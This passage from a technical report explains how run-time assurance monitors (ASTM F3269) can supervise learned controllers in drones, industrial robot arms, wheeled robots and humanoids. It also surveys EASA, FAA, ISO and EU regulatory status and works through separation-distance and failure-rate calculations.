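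F3269 and Issue 02 both treat monitors as useful, but they differ on what else the developer must provide. Under F3269, a developer who buys a network with no record of its training data could still put it behind a DAL A monitor. Under Issue 02, the same developer would have to meet the learning assurance objectives as far as practicable, then justify the monitor as protection against the remaining risk. EASA also considers such protection more likely to be necessary as the network's job becomes more critical.

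EASA has good reasons for its position. A poor network raises the accident rate even with a good monitor, and learning assurance should help find such a network before it flies. There is also no good monitor for some hazards, such as a person on a landing pad whom only the network's camera could detect. In those cases, evidence about the network's detection rate is essential.

The case for F3269 is strongest when the monitor can measure the hazard directly. A geofence monitor with a verified recovery gives a better guarantee against leaving the permitted area than any collection of training images could. Also requiring full learning assurance could add a lot of cost for little extra safety, especially if the developer has to repeat it for every retrained version.

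How much evidence the authority requires about the network should depend on whether the RTA system covers all the serious ways the network could cause harm. If it does, the authority could reasonably ask for less evidence about training, while still requiring a measured intervention rate. If it doesn't, the developer needs learning assurance for the hazards the system doesn't cover. Neither F3269 nor Issue 02 specifies how much evidence about a network a given monitor should replace, so for now developers have to negotiate that for each project.

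### What EASA excludes at levels A and B

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first exclude machine learning from level A and B items. EASA's text confirms this for supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers. For unsupervised learning, which uses examples without answers, EASA at first accepts only DAL D. It cites little operating experience and a lack of accepted ways to meet some of the objectives at the highest levels.

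Bezzecchi and colleagues also write that a network's assurance level cannot be reduced just because the network is part of a larger system. EASA's narrower wording rules out reductions for items within an "AI/ML constituent", which it defines as a group of items containing at least one trained model and the conventional software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs.

Suppose a DAL C constituent contains a network that reads runway signs and a conventional filter that rejects impossible answers. The developer can't use the filter's checks to justify lowering the network to DAL D. But EASA starts from the usual methods for allocating levels across the whole system, and it lets separate constituents have different levels.

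This distinction matters for run-time assurance because a safety monitor can be outside the constituent. EASA's text appears to allow a DAL A job in which a conventional monitor and recovery function have DAL A and the network has DAL C. On the broader reading by Bezzecchi and colleagues, the network might also have to meet DAL A, the level of the whole job, which would rule out using the network. The narrower reading fits the text better but is still an interpretation, so a developer should get EASA's agreement before designing an aircraft that relies on it.

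Issue 02 deferred reinforcement learning to a later update, so even DAL C would not have helped most learned controllers. Controllers like those in the X-62A's dogfights were excluded whatever their assurance level.

### European rules are still in draft

EASA also classifies AI systems by how much authority they have. At Level 1, the system helps a person who makes the decisions. At Level 2, it can decide and act, but a person oversees it fully and can override any action. At Level 3, it acts with little or no human supervision. These levels are separate from the DAL, which depends on the consequences of failure.

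In an example in Issue 02, a drone is at Level 3 if its operator watches a whole fleet and can only terminate a flight after an alarm. The delivery drone near the village would also be at Level 3 if its operator had a similarly limited role. Issue 02's guidance covers only Levels 1 and 2, so it doesn't apply to such a drone, even though a person can end the flight.

In November 2025, EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (Aviación al Día, 2025) reports that the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and both supervised and unsupervised learning. Comments closed in March 2026, and Ryan reported in September that EASA had yet to publish its responses. A second proposal will adapt the general requirements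 to particular parts of aviation.

The most relevant document for learned controllers is the draft of Issue 03 of EASA's concept paper, released in June 2026 (EASA, 2026). It adds reinforcement learning and Level 3 systems, including operations with no person present. Consultation ended in August. The draft is progress for developers of autonomous drones because it gives them a basis for discussion with EASA, but it does not entitle them to approval.

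EASA can already impose its guidance on individual projects. In *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), it set a special condition, which is an extra requirement for a design that existing rules do not fully cover. The condition followed proposals to put neural networks in aircraft and refers to the rules for small aeroplanes. An applicant must meet every applicable objective in EASA's first concept paper, but the condition is not evidence that anyone has done so.

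Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of 2025. In September 2026, EASA (2026) summarised its work for Asian and Pacific authorities, listing guidance, proposed rules and research but no approved product. It would therefore be too early to treat EASA's framework as a proven route to certification.

### ED-324/ARP6983: a shared standard up to level C

The European and American authorities normally avoid duplicate work by accepting the same industry standards, such as DO-178C. SAE and EUROCAE are writing a standard for machine learning, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It adds a stage for data, training and model testing between the existing standards for whole systems and those for individual software and hardware items.

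The first edition of ARP6983 / ED-324 will be of limited use for learned controllers. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's committee slides (*ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025), it covers only supervised learning that stops before deployment, at DAL C and below. Guidance on reinforcement learning will not come before a second edition. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B.

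Progress has been slow. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee was aiming to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists it as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. The page also lists a study of what the standard would need for reinforcement learning, with a target of June 2027. Even if the study is finished on time, the committee will still have to write and agree on the requirements.

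Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA worries the draft may not be ready in time to support the European rules. The FAA objects that the draft focuses on how developers build a network and not enough on how the finished network performs. If two companies delivered identical networks but only one had kept good training records, only that company could show compliance under a process-based standard. The FAA's approach would give more weight to tests of the network itself, which would produce the same results for both.

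The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for measurable properties of the finished network, including its expected error, how much its output changes when the input changes slightly, and whether the data cover the full range of valid inputs. This emphasis on the finished product fits run-time assurance better than a purely process-based approach does. But good average results on these measures don't show what happens in the rare cases that a safety monitor has to handle.

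### The FAA and Collins's cruise-level adviser

The FAA is learning from individual projects before it writes general rules. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency's 2024 roadmap for AI safety calls for using existing certification methods where they work, relying on industry standards and starting gradually with less critical functions. The FAA sees experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights as good places to gain experience. It plans to focus its first approvals on networks that do not keep learning after deployment.

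When a project raises a new certification question, the FAA can settle it through an issue paper, which records the question and the evidence that the applicant and the agency agree will answer it. Collins Aerospace used this process for a neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The compact network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computing power.

Collins deliberately chose a simple case. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so the function needs only DAL D. Collins gave the FAA descriptions of the network, its operating conditions, and its training data and process, along with test results against the requirements. The two sides then agreed on how this evidence could show compliance, and the FAA approved the issue paper. The agreement applies to several of the FAA's Technical Standard Orders, which set minimum performance standards for types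 of aircraft equipment.

This precedent is useful because it shows that the FAA can agree on evidence for a neural network under existing rules. But the agreement covers how to comply, and Bezzecchi and colleagues do not report approval of the finished product. Cofer works for Collins, so the account comes partly from the applicant.

The Collins case is a weak precedent for a learned controller. The system has no direct control over the aircraft, and the pilot can ignore a bad recommendation. Collins also gave the FAA evidence about the network itself instead of relying on an automatic monitor and recovery function. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that the network got no reduction in assurance for being only one part of the software. The case therefore doesn't show that the FAA would accept an unassured network behind a DAL A monitor.

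### F3269 as a means of compliance

ASTM International expected applicants to use the 2017 edition of F3269 as a means of compliance, which is a method that an authority accepts for showing that a design meets a rule. ASTM was more cautious in the 2021 edition, noting that there was not yet any accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial drones with complex functions (ASTM, 2021).

Mike Vukas, an FAA software specialist, co-wrote the paper by Nagarajan and colleagues and supplied the standard's example of a machine-learning autopilot. His involvement shows that people inside the agency took the idea seriously, but one employee's example does not commit the FAA to accepting it.

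A developer should therefore ask for written agreement on F3269 that names the edition, the aircraft and the operation. An agreement for a small piloted aeroplane may not carry over to a drone that flies beyond its operator's sight, because the rules and the available recoveries differ.

Published guidance, drafts and decisions on individual projects are easy to confuse, so this table separates them.

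| Document | What it is | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| F3269-21 | Industry standard | Published 2021 | Any complex function within an RTA system |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance | Published March 2024 | Supervised learning up to DAL C; unsupervised learning at DAL D |
| FAA roadmap | Strategy | Published 2024 | Principles, without detailed certification rules |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposed EU rules | Comments closed March 2026 | Level 1 and 2 systems |
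| EASA concept paper, Issue 03 | Draft guidance | Comments closed August 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning and Level 3 systems |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft industry standard | Due 31 December 2026 | Supervised learning up to DAL C |
| EASA special condition | Requirement for applicants | Final since April 2022 | Machine learning in small aeroplanes |
| Collins issue paper | FAA agreement on evidence | Approved | One DAL D cruise-level adviser |

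None of these documents is an approval of a learned controller that flies an aircraft behind a certified monitor.

### Agree on the argument before building

The developer should talk to the authority before settling the design, because so much is still undecided. EASA's September summary advises authorities to ask about the intended function, operating limits, human role, data sources, test evidence and monitoring in service before they discuss detailed approval routes. For an RTA system, the developer should also bring a list of hazards, with the monitor and recovery function that cover each one.

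For the village drone, the list might show that the geofence monitor covers flight over houses, but that nothing covers a collision with a person at the delivery point. The authority may then accept limited evidence about how the network steers between villages but ask for much more about how it detects people. Learning this early gives the developer time to add another sensor or restrict deliveries to fenced areas. If the authority asked for the extra evidence only after the flight tests, the developer could have to redo much of the work.

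The most valuable agreement with the regulator may be about updates. The 2021 edition of F3269 is meant to make updates easier, but learning assurance ties the evidence to a particular version of the network, and the FAA plans to start with networks that stay fixed. A developer who chooses run-time assurance to retrain often could still have to ask for approval each time.

The developer can propose a written procedure for updates as part of the original approval. It could allow new network weights without a full review if the monitor, recovery function and operating conditions stay the same, the intervention rate stays below an agreed limit, and takeovers begin in states that the recovery trials covered. An update that fails any of these requirements would go back to the authority. Without such an agreement, run-time assurance may make retraining technically easy but no faster to approve.

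## Apply the method to a learned robot arm or wheeled robot

An industrial robot already has most of the architecture that F3269 describes. Its safety functions detect people and stop the arm, whatever program is moving it. A designer who replaces that program with a learned controller can keep those safety functions and use F3269 to check them for gaps. Researchers have also put a learned controller on a wheeled robot with a fuller version of the architecture, in which a verified backup controller takes over the driving instead of just stopping the robot.

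### The parts that a robot cell already has

ISO 10218 covers industrial robots (Part 1) and the cells they work in (Part 2). ISO 13849 defines the performance levels for their safety functions. ISO published a new edition of ISO 10218 in February 2025. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that Part 1 now requires more than 20 safety functions, up from just a few in the 2011 edition.

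Suppose a learned controller moves an arm that packs boxes, and one side of its cell is open so that people can bring parts. A safety-rated laser scanner monitors the floor on that side. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a kind of cell in which the scanner supervises a protective field near the arm and a warning field around the protective field. The arm slows down as a person crosses the warning field. If the person enters the protective field, the safety controller commands a protective stop, and the motors no longer follow any commands the learned controller is still sending.

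| F3269 | Counterpart in the robot cell |
|---|---|
| Complex function | The learned controller |
| Input manager | Self-tests in the scanner and comparison of duplicate joint sensors |
| Safety monitor | The safety controller, which checks separation, speed and position |
| RTA switch | The safety controller's outputs to the motor drives |
| Recovery function | The protective stop, or a reduced speed |
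| Predefined bound | The arm must stop before a person can reach it |
| Trigger threshold | The separation distance at which the stop begins |
| Design assurance level | Performance level |

The aviation method fits robots least well at the switch, because a robot's safety controller usually has no recovery commands to pass on. Instead, it brakes the motors and then holds the arm still or cuts the power.

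A wheeled robot can use the same parts, with brakes on its wheels. However, ANSI's summary of ISO 10218-1 lists mobility among the hazards that the standard doesn't cover, so the designer needs another standard for driving, such as ISO 3691-4 for driverless industrial trucks.

### The required performance level

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 required PL d for safety functions in general. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that Part 2 now gives each function its own default level. The default is PL d for the protective stop and for reduced speed, which is capped at 250 mm/s, and PL c for the emergency stop button. A designer who chooses a different level has to justify it with a more thorough risk assessment. Part 1 also has a new class for robots too weak to cause serious harm, which usually need only PL b.

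Under ISO 13849, PL d means that dangerous failures occur at an average rate between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ per hour. A dangerous failure is one that leaves the safety function unable to work when it is needed. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 also required a design in which no single fault disables the function, which usually means two channels. In KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), an interview about the draft, two of the company's safety specialists say a single channel could be enough if its dangerous failure rate is below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

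That is one dangerous failure in about 258 years of continuous operation. A company with 1,000 such robots running day and night could still expect about four a year. Aviation's threshold of 10⁻⁹ per hour is more than 400 times stricter, but it applies to failures that could destroy an airliner.

These rates cover random hardware faults, and the standards address software mistakes with development rules, as DO-178C does. Hardware faults differ from the failed recoveries in the accident-rate formula. If a stop circuit breaks, the next person to approach is in danger, but the failure is then obvious and someone repairs it. Accidents from such faults can't be more frequent than the faults themselves, however often the arm has to stop, but a separation distance that is too short can fail at every intervention. A learned controller that often moves toward people therefore still raises the risk,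 even behind a PL d stop.

### Calculate the separation distance

The safety controller has to start the stop early enough for the arm to be still before a person reaches it. ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that work near people, gave the formula for this distance. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) reports that it is now in a mandatory annex of ISO 10218. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* writes it as:

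*S*_p = *S*_h + *S*_r + *S*_s + *C* + *Z*_d + *Z*_r

*S*_h is how far the person walks before the arm stops. *S*_r is how far the arm moves before it starts to brake, and *S*_s is its braking distance. *C* allows for the person's reach. *Z*_d and *Z*_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the arm.

Suppose a person walks toward the arm at 1.6 m/s while the arm moves toward the person at 1.0 m/s. The safety system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then takes 0.4 seconds and 0.2 metres to stop. A slower arm, for comparison, moves at 0.25 m/s and takes 0.1 seconds to brake.

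| Term | Arm at 1.0 m/s | Arm at 0.25 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's movement | 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.80 m | 1.6 × 0.2 = 0.32 m |
| Arm's movement before braking | 0.10 m | 0.025 m |
| Arm's braking distance | 0.20 m | 0.013 m |
| Total before allowances | 1.10 m | 0.36 m |

Slowing down cuts the distance by two thirds, mainly because the person has less time to walk. The person's movement accounts for 73% of the distance at the higher speed and 89% at the lower one. A designer who wants a smaller protective field should therefore try to shorten the total stopping time.

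*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives the allowance for reach through a light curtain, a row of beams across an opening, as 8(*d* − 14) millimetres, where *d* is the width in millimetres of the narrowest object the curtain detects. For a 30-millimetre curtain, the allowance is 128 millimetres. The same rules use 2.0 m/s instead of 1.6 m/s for the speed of a reaching hand, which would raise the 1.10-metre distance to 1.30 metres. The arm's own position error is usually only about 0.1 millimetres, according to *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance*, so most of the measurement error comes from the sensor that locates the person.

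The delays correspond closely to the timing budget for the delivery drone. The split of the arm's reaction time in this table is illustrative.

| Stage | Robot arm | Arm at 1.0 m/s | Drone at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input delay | The scanner finishes a sweep and checks its data | 0.06 s | 0.2 s |
| Decision delay | The safety controller detects the person and commands a stop | 0.02 s | 0.1 s |
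| Start of recovery | The brakes begin to act | 0.02 s | 0.5 s |
| Completion of recovery | The arm comes to rest | 0.40 s | 3.2 s |
| Total | | 0.50 s | 4.0 s |

Unlike the drone's fence, a person keeps moving until the arm has stopped, so the designer has to multiply the person's speed by the full half second.

### Errors that a learned controller makes more likely

The usual calculation assumes that the arm keeps a constant speed until it starts to brake. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) points this out and proposes a filter that predicts the whole stop. A learned controller might accelerate the arm during the reaction time. If the arm is moving at 0.25 m/s and speeds up at 2.5 m/s², it reaches 0.5 m/s before the brakes act. It then needs 0.2 seconds to stop, and the required distance rises from 0.36 to 0.57 metres. The designer should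 calculate the distance from the highest speed the arm could reach before braking rather than from its measured speed.

Slowing down before stopping also takes more room than stopping at once. If the arm first slows from 1.0 to 0.25 m/s and then has to stop, the safety system's 0.1-second reaction time counts twice. The slowdown must therefore begin 1.29 metres from the person, before allowances, instead of 1.10. Slowing first lets the arm keep working at low speed with someone half a metre away. But the learned controller may not slow the arm when told to, so the safety controller has to measure the speed itself and stop the arm at 1.10 metres if it is still moving fast.

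A wheeled robot usually needs much more room. If it drives at 1.5 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and takes 1.5 seconds to brake, the total is about 3.8 metres. A wet floor or a heavier load would increase that.

### What F3269 adds

ISO 10218 already requires a risk assessment, so a careful designer may find many gaps without using the aviation standard, F3269. Its coverage check makes the search more systematic.

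| Condition | Can a monitor detect it? | Does the stop work? | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person walks in on the open side | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A person leans in above the scanner's beam | No | Yes | No |
| The arm lifts a part heavier than those in the braking tests | The scanner detects people but not the weight | Too late | No |
| The gripper lets go of a part at high speed | No | The part keeps moving | No |

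Conventional equipment can close these gaps. A light curtain would detect a person who leans in, a load sensor could reject heavy parts, and a screen could catch thrown parts. A conventional program would probably never throw a part, so its designer might reasonably leave out the row for thrown parts, but a learned controller could throw one after an unusual camera image.

F3269 is also stricter about data, requiring the input manager to check all data for dynamic consistency and to report their accuracy, update rate and delay. A scanner's self-test finds faults in the scanner, but the separation distance also depends on the weight of the part and the length of the tool. If the learned controller supplies those values, an error in the network can shorten the calculated braking distance. The safety controller should measure the weight and length independently or assume the worst permitted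 values.

F3269 allows recoveries other than stopping. The monitor can switch between recoveries and must have a rule for choosing one, such as picking the lowest risk. ASTM also recommends that a recovery function signal the monitor when it can't work. An arm could first withdraw along a verified path and stop only if something blocks that path. This would help when a stop would leave the arm pressing on someone, but the designer then has to show that the arm can't hit anyone else as it withdraws.

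Finally, F3269 allows for changes to the supervised function. Factories have always reprogrammed their robots, and the protective stop works the same way with every program. A retrained network still needs the checks it would need on an aircraft. For this arm, that means comparing how often it stops, how fast it moves near people and where it carries its load before and after retraining. A new version that saves time by swinging parts over the open side may operate outside the conditions that the risk assessment covered.

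### A wheeled robot trained by imitation

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) reports the most complete recent test of this approach on a learned robot. The two-wheel-drive robot is meant for jobs such as delivering parcels along a sidewalk. The predefined bound requires it to stay within 1 metre of its planned path.

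The learned controller is a neural network trained by behavioural cloning, which means it learned to copy recordings of people driving the robot by hand. Two recovery functions back up the network. Both are versions of a conventional controller that steers toward a point a short way ahead on the path. The version that aims for 1.0 m/s can recover from a wider range of positions, while the version that aims for 1.5 m/s usually gets back to the path sooner.

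The team worked out the recoverable set before the robot drove anywhere:

1. They found a core region of small errors in position and heading. A mathematical proof shows that the recovery controller always reduces the errors there, for every permitted bend in the path.
2. They divided the larger errors into small cells. For each cell, software calculated bounds on every path the robot could take from it over 3.5 seconds.
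3. If all those paths stayed within 1 metre and reached the core region, the cell became part of the recoverable set. Otherwise the software split the cell and tried again.

This took about 100 minutes per controller on a laptop. Which cells are safe depends on how sharply the path bends, so the robot checks the path ahead and uses only the cells that are safe for those bends. On gentle curves, this leaves the network more cells than a single set that had to be safe on every curve.

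In each 0.05-second cycle, the monitor accepts the network's command if at least one of the two recovery controllers could bring the robot back from the predicted state. If neither could, the last controller that passed the check takes over. The network gets control back when the robot reaches the core region.

The team first tested the switching with a conventional controller in place of the network. They injected faults by swapping left and right in its steering corrections. In 4,000 simulated runs that used the same model as the proof, predicting a single cycle ahead was enough, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres. The physical robot did much worse with that setting. This table combines the results for three curves and three recovery controllers.

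| How far ahead the monitor predicts | Interventions | Times the robot crossed the 1-metre bound | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 0.50 s | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

The proof was correct for the model, but the model leaves out wheel slip, motor delays and acceleration limits. Predicting further ahead makes the monitor act sooner, which provides a safety buffer. The team chose how far ahead to predict by trial and suggests including the missing effects in the proof instead. Even with no crossings in seventy interventions, the failure rate could be as high as 4.2% per intervention, at 95% confidence.

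The three crossings at 0.50 seconds all happened when the system could use both recovery controllers. Jäger and colleagues attribute them to direct switches to the faster one. In simulation, access to both controllers had let the robot stray further before a takeover was necessary, which gave the supervised controller more freedom. On the real robot, the extra option used up a margin that was already small. A designer who adds a recovery function should therefore test the switches between recoveries as well as each recovery alone.

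The team then let the neural network drive the robot along an outdoor track three times, with the monitor predicting 0.6 seconds ahead. The robot stayed within 0.41 metres of the path. The recovery controllers took over three times in total, each time for about a second at most, and always at the last sharp bend. These figures exclude the start and end of the track, where breaks in the planned path also triggered takeovers.

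This result is promising for a learned controller on real hardware, but three successful interventions are very little evidence of reliability. The team did not report how far the network would have strayed without intervention, so some of the takeovers may have been unnecessary. The reversed steering was a fault in a conventional controller, and a network may make different mistakes.

Several parts of F3269 are missing as well. The software ran in ROS 2, an open-source robot framework without a safety rating. The monitor relies on the robot's position estimate, so an error of half a metre could put the robot off the sidewalk without the monitor detecting it. The monitor's calculation took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.1 milliseconds in the slowest of 81,749 cycles. That is well within 50 milliseconds, but the team has not proved an upper limit. The monitor also checks only the distance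 from the path, so a delivery robot would still need a scanner and a protective stop for people who step in front of it.

### Learned robots in factories

*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) reports how much the conventional approach slows production. Its safety system surrounds each link of the robot with an imaginary sphere and stops the robot if a person enters one. The spheres grow when the robot speeds up and shrink when it slows down, so the distance at which a person triggers a stop depends on the robot's speed. Production took 11% longer than it would have with no interventions. A more conventional system, which slows the robot according to a person's distance, added more time.

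An 11% penalty is small enough for many factories to accept. However, the system recalculates the spheres only every 0.1 seconds, and a person could enter one just after a calculation. At a combined approach speed of 2.6 m/s, the gap would shrink by another 26 centimetres before the next calculation, so the designer has to include this interval in the reaction time.

Researchers also want to use the architecture with much larger models, including those that turn camera images and spoken instructions directly into movements. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose a Simplex layer around such models. They would also have the large model help build an explicit map of objects and their relationships instead of controlling the robot directly. Other software would use that map to plan and check actions.

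This would let a monitor check rules such as "keep the knife away from the person", which a laser scanner can't do. But the map comes partly from neural networks, so under F3269 an input manager would have to validate it before the monitor could use it. Zheng and colleagues recognise that the map may be wrong and want it to include its own uncertainty. They propose a research agenda and don't test the combined system on a robot.

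### How European law treats the split

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and repeals the 2006 Machinery Directive the same day, as the Northern Ireland Assembly confirms. Some older summaries give 14 January, the date before a correction (IBF Solutions lists the corrected dates).

ISO 10218:2025 became a harmonised standard under the old Directive on 7 September 2026. A manufacturer who follows it can presume that a robot meets the legal requirements the standard covers. IBF Solutions reports that the standard is listed under the Directive but does not report a listing under the Regulation, so a manufacturer who will sell robots after 20 January should check whether the EU has listed it there too.

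The Regulation's strictest rules on machine learning apply when it performs a safety function. An outside body must assess safety components that have "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. It is unclear whether this includes a network that stops learning before it goes on sale. Cristal Standards (2025), a weak source on a point of law, reads the phrase as including behaviour learned in training. On that reading, a neural network that detects people on camera and stops the arm would need outside assessment, but one that only directs the arm to pack boxes would not, because the scanner and the protective stop perform the safety function.

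A separate amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moves the detailed requirements for high-risk AI in machinery out of the AI Act and into the Machinery Regulation. It came into force on 27 July. The European Commission has to write the requirements, which must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) expects that manufacturers will then, in principle, avoid separate assessments under the two laws. Until specific machinery standards exist, manufacturers can use suitable standards written for the AI Act.

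The amendment also clarifies that AI that only automates a task or improves performance does not perform a safety function just because it is inside a machine. This favours a learned controller behind conventional safety functions. However, a component also counts as a safety component if its failure endangers people. A learned controller could count for this reason if it can hurt someone in a way the protective stop doesn't prevent, such as by throwing a part. An F3269-style coverage argument would be good evidence that it can't, though no authority has yet said that such an argument is enough.

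Retraining the network after a sale may count as a "substantial modification" under the Machinery Regulation, which covers unplanned physical or digital changes that create a new hazard or increase a risk enough to require new protective measures. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties. It therefore makes sense to plan for updates in the original risk assessment, with limits on speed, load and working area that conventional safety functions enforce for every version of the network.

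### Standards for AI and functional safety

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, makes the same distinction as the law between AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment. The packing arm falls under the second case. TR 5469 also covers AI tools that help engineers design safety functions.

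*Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* uses neural networks to locate people near a robot and sets the robot's speed from the result. This could let the robot work faster, but it makes the networks part of the safety function. If they miss a person, the safety controller won't slow the arm for them. The designer would need either evidence that the networks themselves are reliable or a conventional scanner that stops the arm regardless of the networks' output.

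TR 5469 is a technical report, so it describes methods without setting requirements. ISO and IEC are turning it into a multi-part technical specification, TS 22440. Its scope, as BSI describes it, is like that of TR 5469 in including conventional safety functions around a system that uses AI. The German standards body DIN lists February 2025 as the start of the project for Part 1, which will contain the requirements. Part 3, which will contain worked examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to its ISO/IEC project record. A designer can use TR 5469 now to explain the split to an assessor, but can't yet claim compliance with a finished TS 22440.

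## Where the aviation method does not carry over to robots

Run-time assurance suits aircraft partly because aircraft are easy to supervise. Designers usually know a manoeuvre that leads to safety, and the main dangers can be detected from quantities such as altitude, which sensors measure directly. Engineers can also predict how an aircraft will move, and trained people operate it under strict rules. Robots differ on all these points. The differences are manageable for a fixed factory arm but serious for a walking robot in a home.

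### Stopping does not always make a robot safe

A fixed robot arm can recover more easily than an aircraft because it can brake and stay where it is, whereas an F-16 diving at the ground has to pull up. This is why the arm's protective stop is simple enough to certify.

Stopping a robot safely is harder when its gripper is holding something. A gripper that opens when it loses power drops its load, and one that stays closed may keep a person's hand trapped. *Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026) sorts 126 recorded events between people and humanoid robots by type of accident. Crushing or pinching during a handover accounts for 9.5% of the events and dropped objects for 8.7%. These shares can help in deciding which accidents to plan for, but they don't show the rate of such accidents per hour of work. In a factory, where the arm handles a short list of known parts, the designer can choose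 a gripper that still holds those parts when it loses power but grips too weakly to injure a hand.

The most common type, at 14.3%, is a robot falling onto a person. A two-legged robot falls when it loses power, so the usual emergency stop creates a new hazard. In an ordinary emergency stop, two heavy-duty switches called contactors cut the power, and a Siemens reference design lists their dangerous failure rate as 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, a Siemens study, explains that a humanoid has to replace the contactors with the controller that keeps it balanced. Nobody has established how often that controller fails, so the whole stop has no known failure rate, however reliable the light curtain and safety controller are.

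The Siemens team built a 3 by 1.5 metre cell around a Unitree G1, a small humanoid. They cut its communication link in four different ways, three times each. The robot came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds in all 12 tests. These results are encouraging, but 12 successes are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 22% at 95% confidence.

The stop is also slow. When someone breaks the light curtain, the safety equipment and the wireless link normally take at most 0.12 seconds to respond, but the robot may then need another second to stop. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 1.8 metres in the combined time, more than the width of the cell. Braking harder may not help, because an abrupt stop can topple the robot. If one foot is in the air, the robot has to finish the step before it can stop.

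The states from which such a stop works are also harder to find for a robot than for an aircraft. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, recorded a G1 humanoid taking an object from a conveyor cart, carrying it and putting it down. They simulated a stop from thousands of moments in those recordings, and about 35% of the stops ended in a fall or a collision. In the typical failure for this task, the upper body hit something while the legs stood still, because the stopping controller moves the arms to a fixed pose regardless of the surroundings. They suggest adding a second recovery that first moves the robot to a state from which it can stop.

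For a walking robot, unlike an aircraft, recovery is not much simpler than the task, because keeping the robot upright is a large part of what its main controller does. If stopping depends on a learned balancing controller, the recovery function is itself a complex function, which F3269 doesn't allow.

### Falling with less damage

A robot that can't avoid falling could at least fall in a way that limits damage. Going limp is a poor choice, since it produced the highest accelerations and joint forces of the methods compared in *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025). An ordinary controller may not do better. In *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a controller without special training for falls produced larger contact forces than holding a default pose.

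*SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains two networks for the G1 that serve as a monitor and a recovery function. The first predicts when a fall has become unavoidable, and the second then takes over and moves the body to soften the impact. Compared with unprotected falls, the system cut peak contact force by 68.3% and peak joint torque by 78.4%.

Padding also helps humanoids survive falls. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) reports that an unprotected humanoid suffered severe damage after one or two hard falls, while the same model with soft protectors got through more than thirty in a row.

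These results concern damage to the robot, and a fall that protects the robot may not protect a person beneath it. In training, Meng and colleagues penalised impacts to the robot's head and hands at least 1,000 times as heavily as impacts to sturdier parts, which could encourage it to land on its torso. People would also get little warning, because the team trained the predictor to recognise the last 100 milliseconds before impact, in which a walking person moves 16 centimetres. Both networks are also unassured, so under F3269 they could not serve as the certified recovery, though they could reduce the harm if that recovery failed.

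For now, keeping people at a distance is the most reliable protection. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the company's humanoid, Digit, used to fall if it lost contact with an external safety controller. Agility then put a safety controller on board and added a controlled stop, which keeps the motors powered until the robot can halt without falling, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. Even so, Agility kept every Digit it deployed behind barriers.

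In September 2026, Agility unveiled a fifth version of its humanoid, designed to work near people without barriers. According to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), it can stop or sit down when someone is too close. Sitting is a promising recovery because a seated robot should stay still without power, although it still has to balance while sitting down. On flat floors, a wide wheeled base avoids most of the balance problem.

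### ISO 25785-1 is still a draft

Existing standards don't fully cover balancing robots used in industry. According to BSI, ISO 10218 leaves out mobility, ISO 3691-4 excludes robots that balance actively, and ISO 13482, for service robots, doesn't cover industry. These gaps led to a proposal for a new standard, ISO 25785-1, which will set safety requirements for industrial mobile robots that could become unstable without power, whether they have legs or wheels.

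ISO had a working draft in June 2025, and a year later its catalogue listed a committee draft under consultation. According to DIN, the project to adopt the standard in Europe started in January 2026. National standards bodies normally vote on a later draft before publication, so the requirements could still change, and no manufacturer can yet claim to meet the finished standard.

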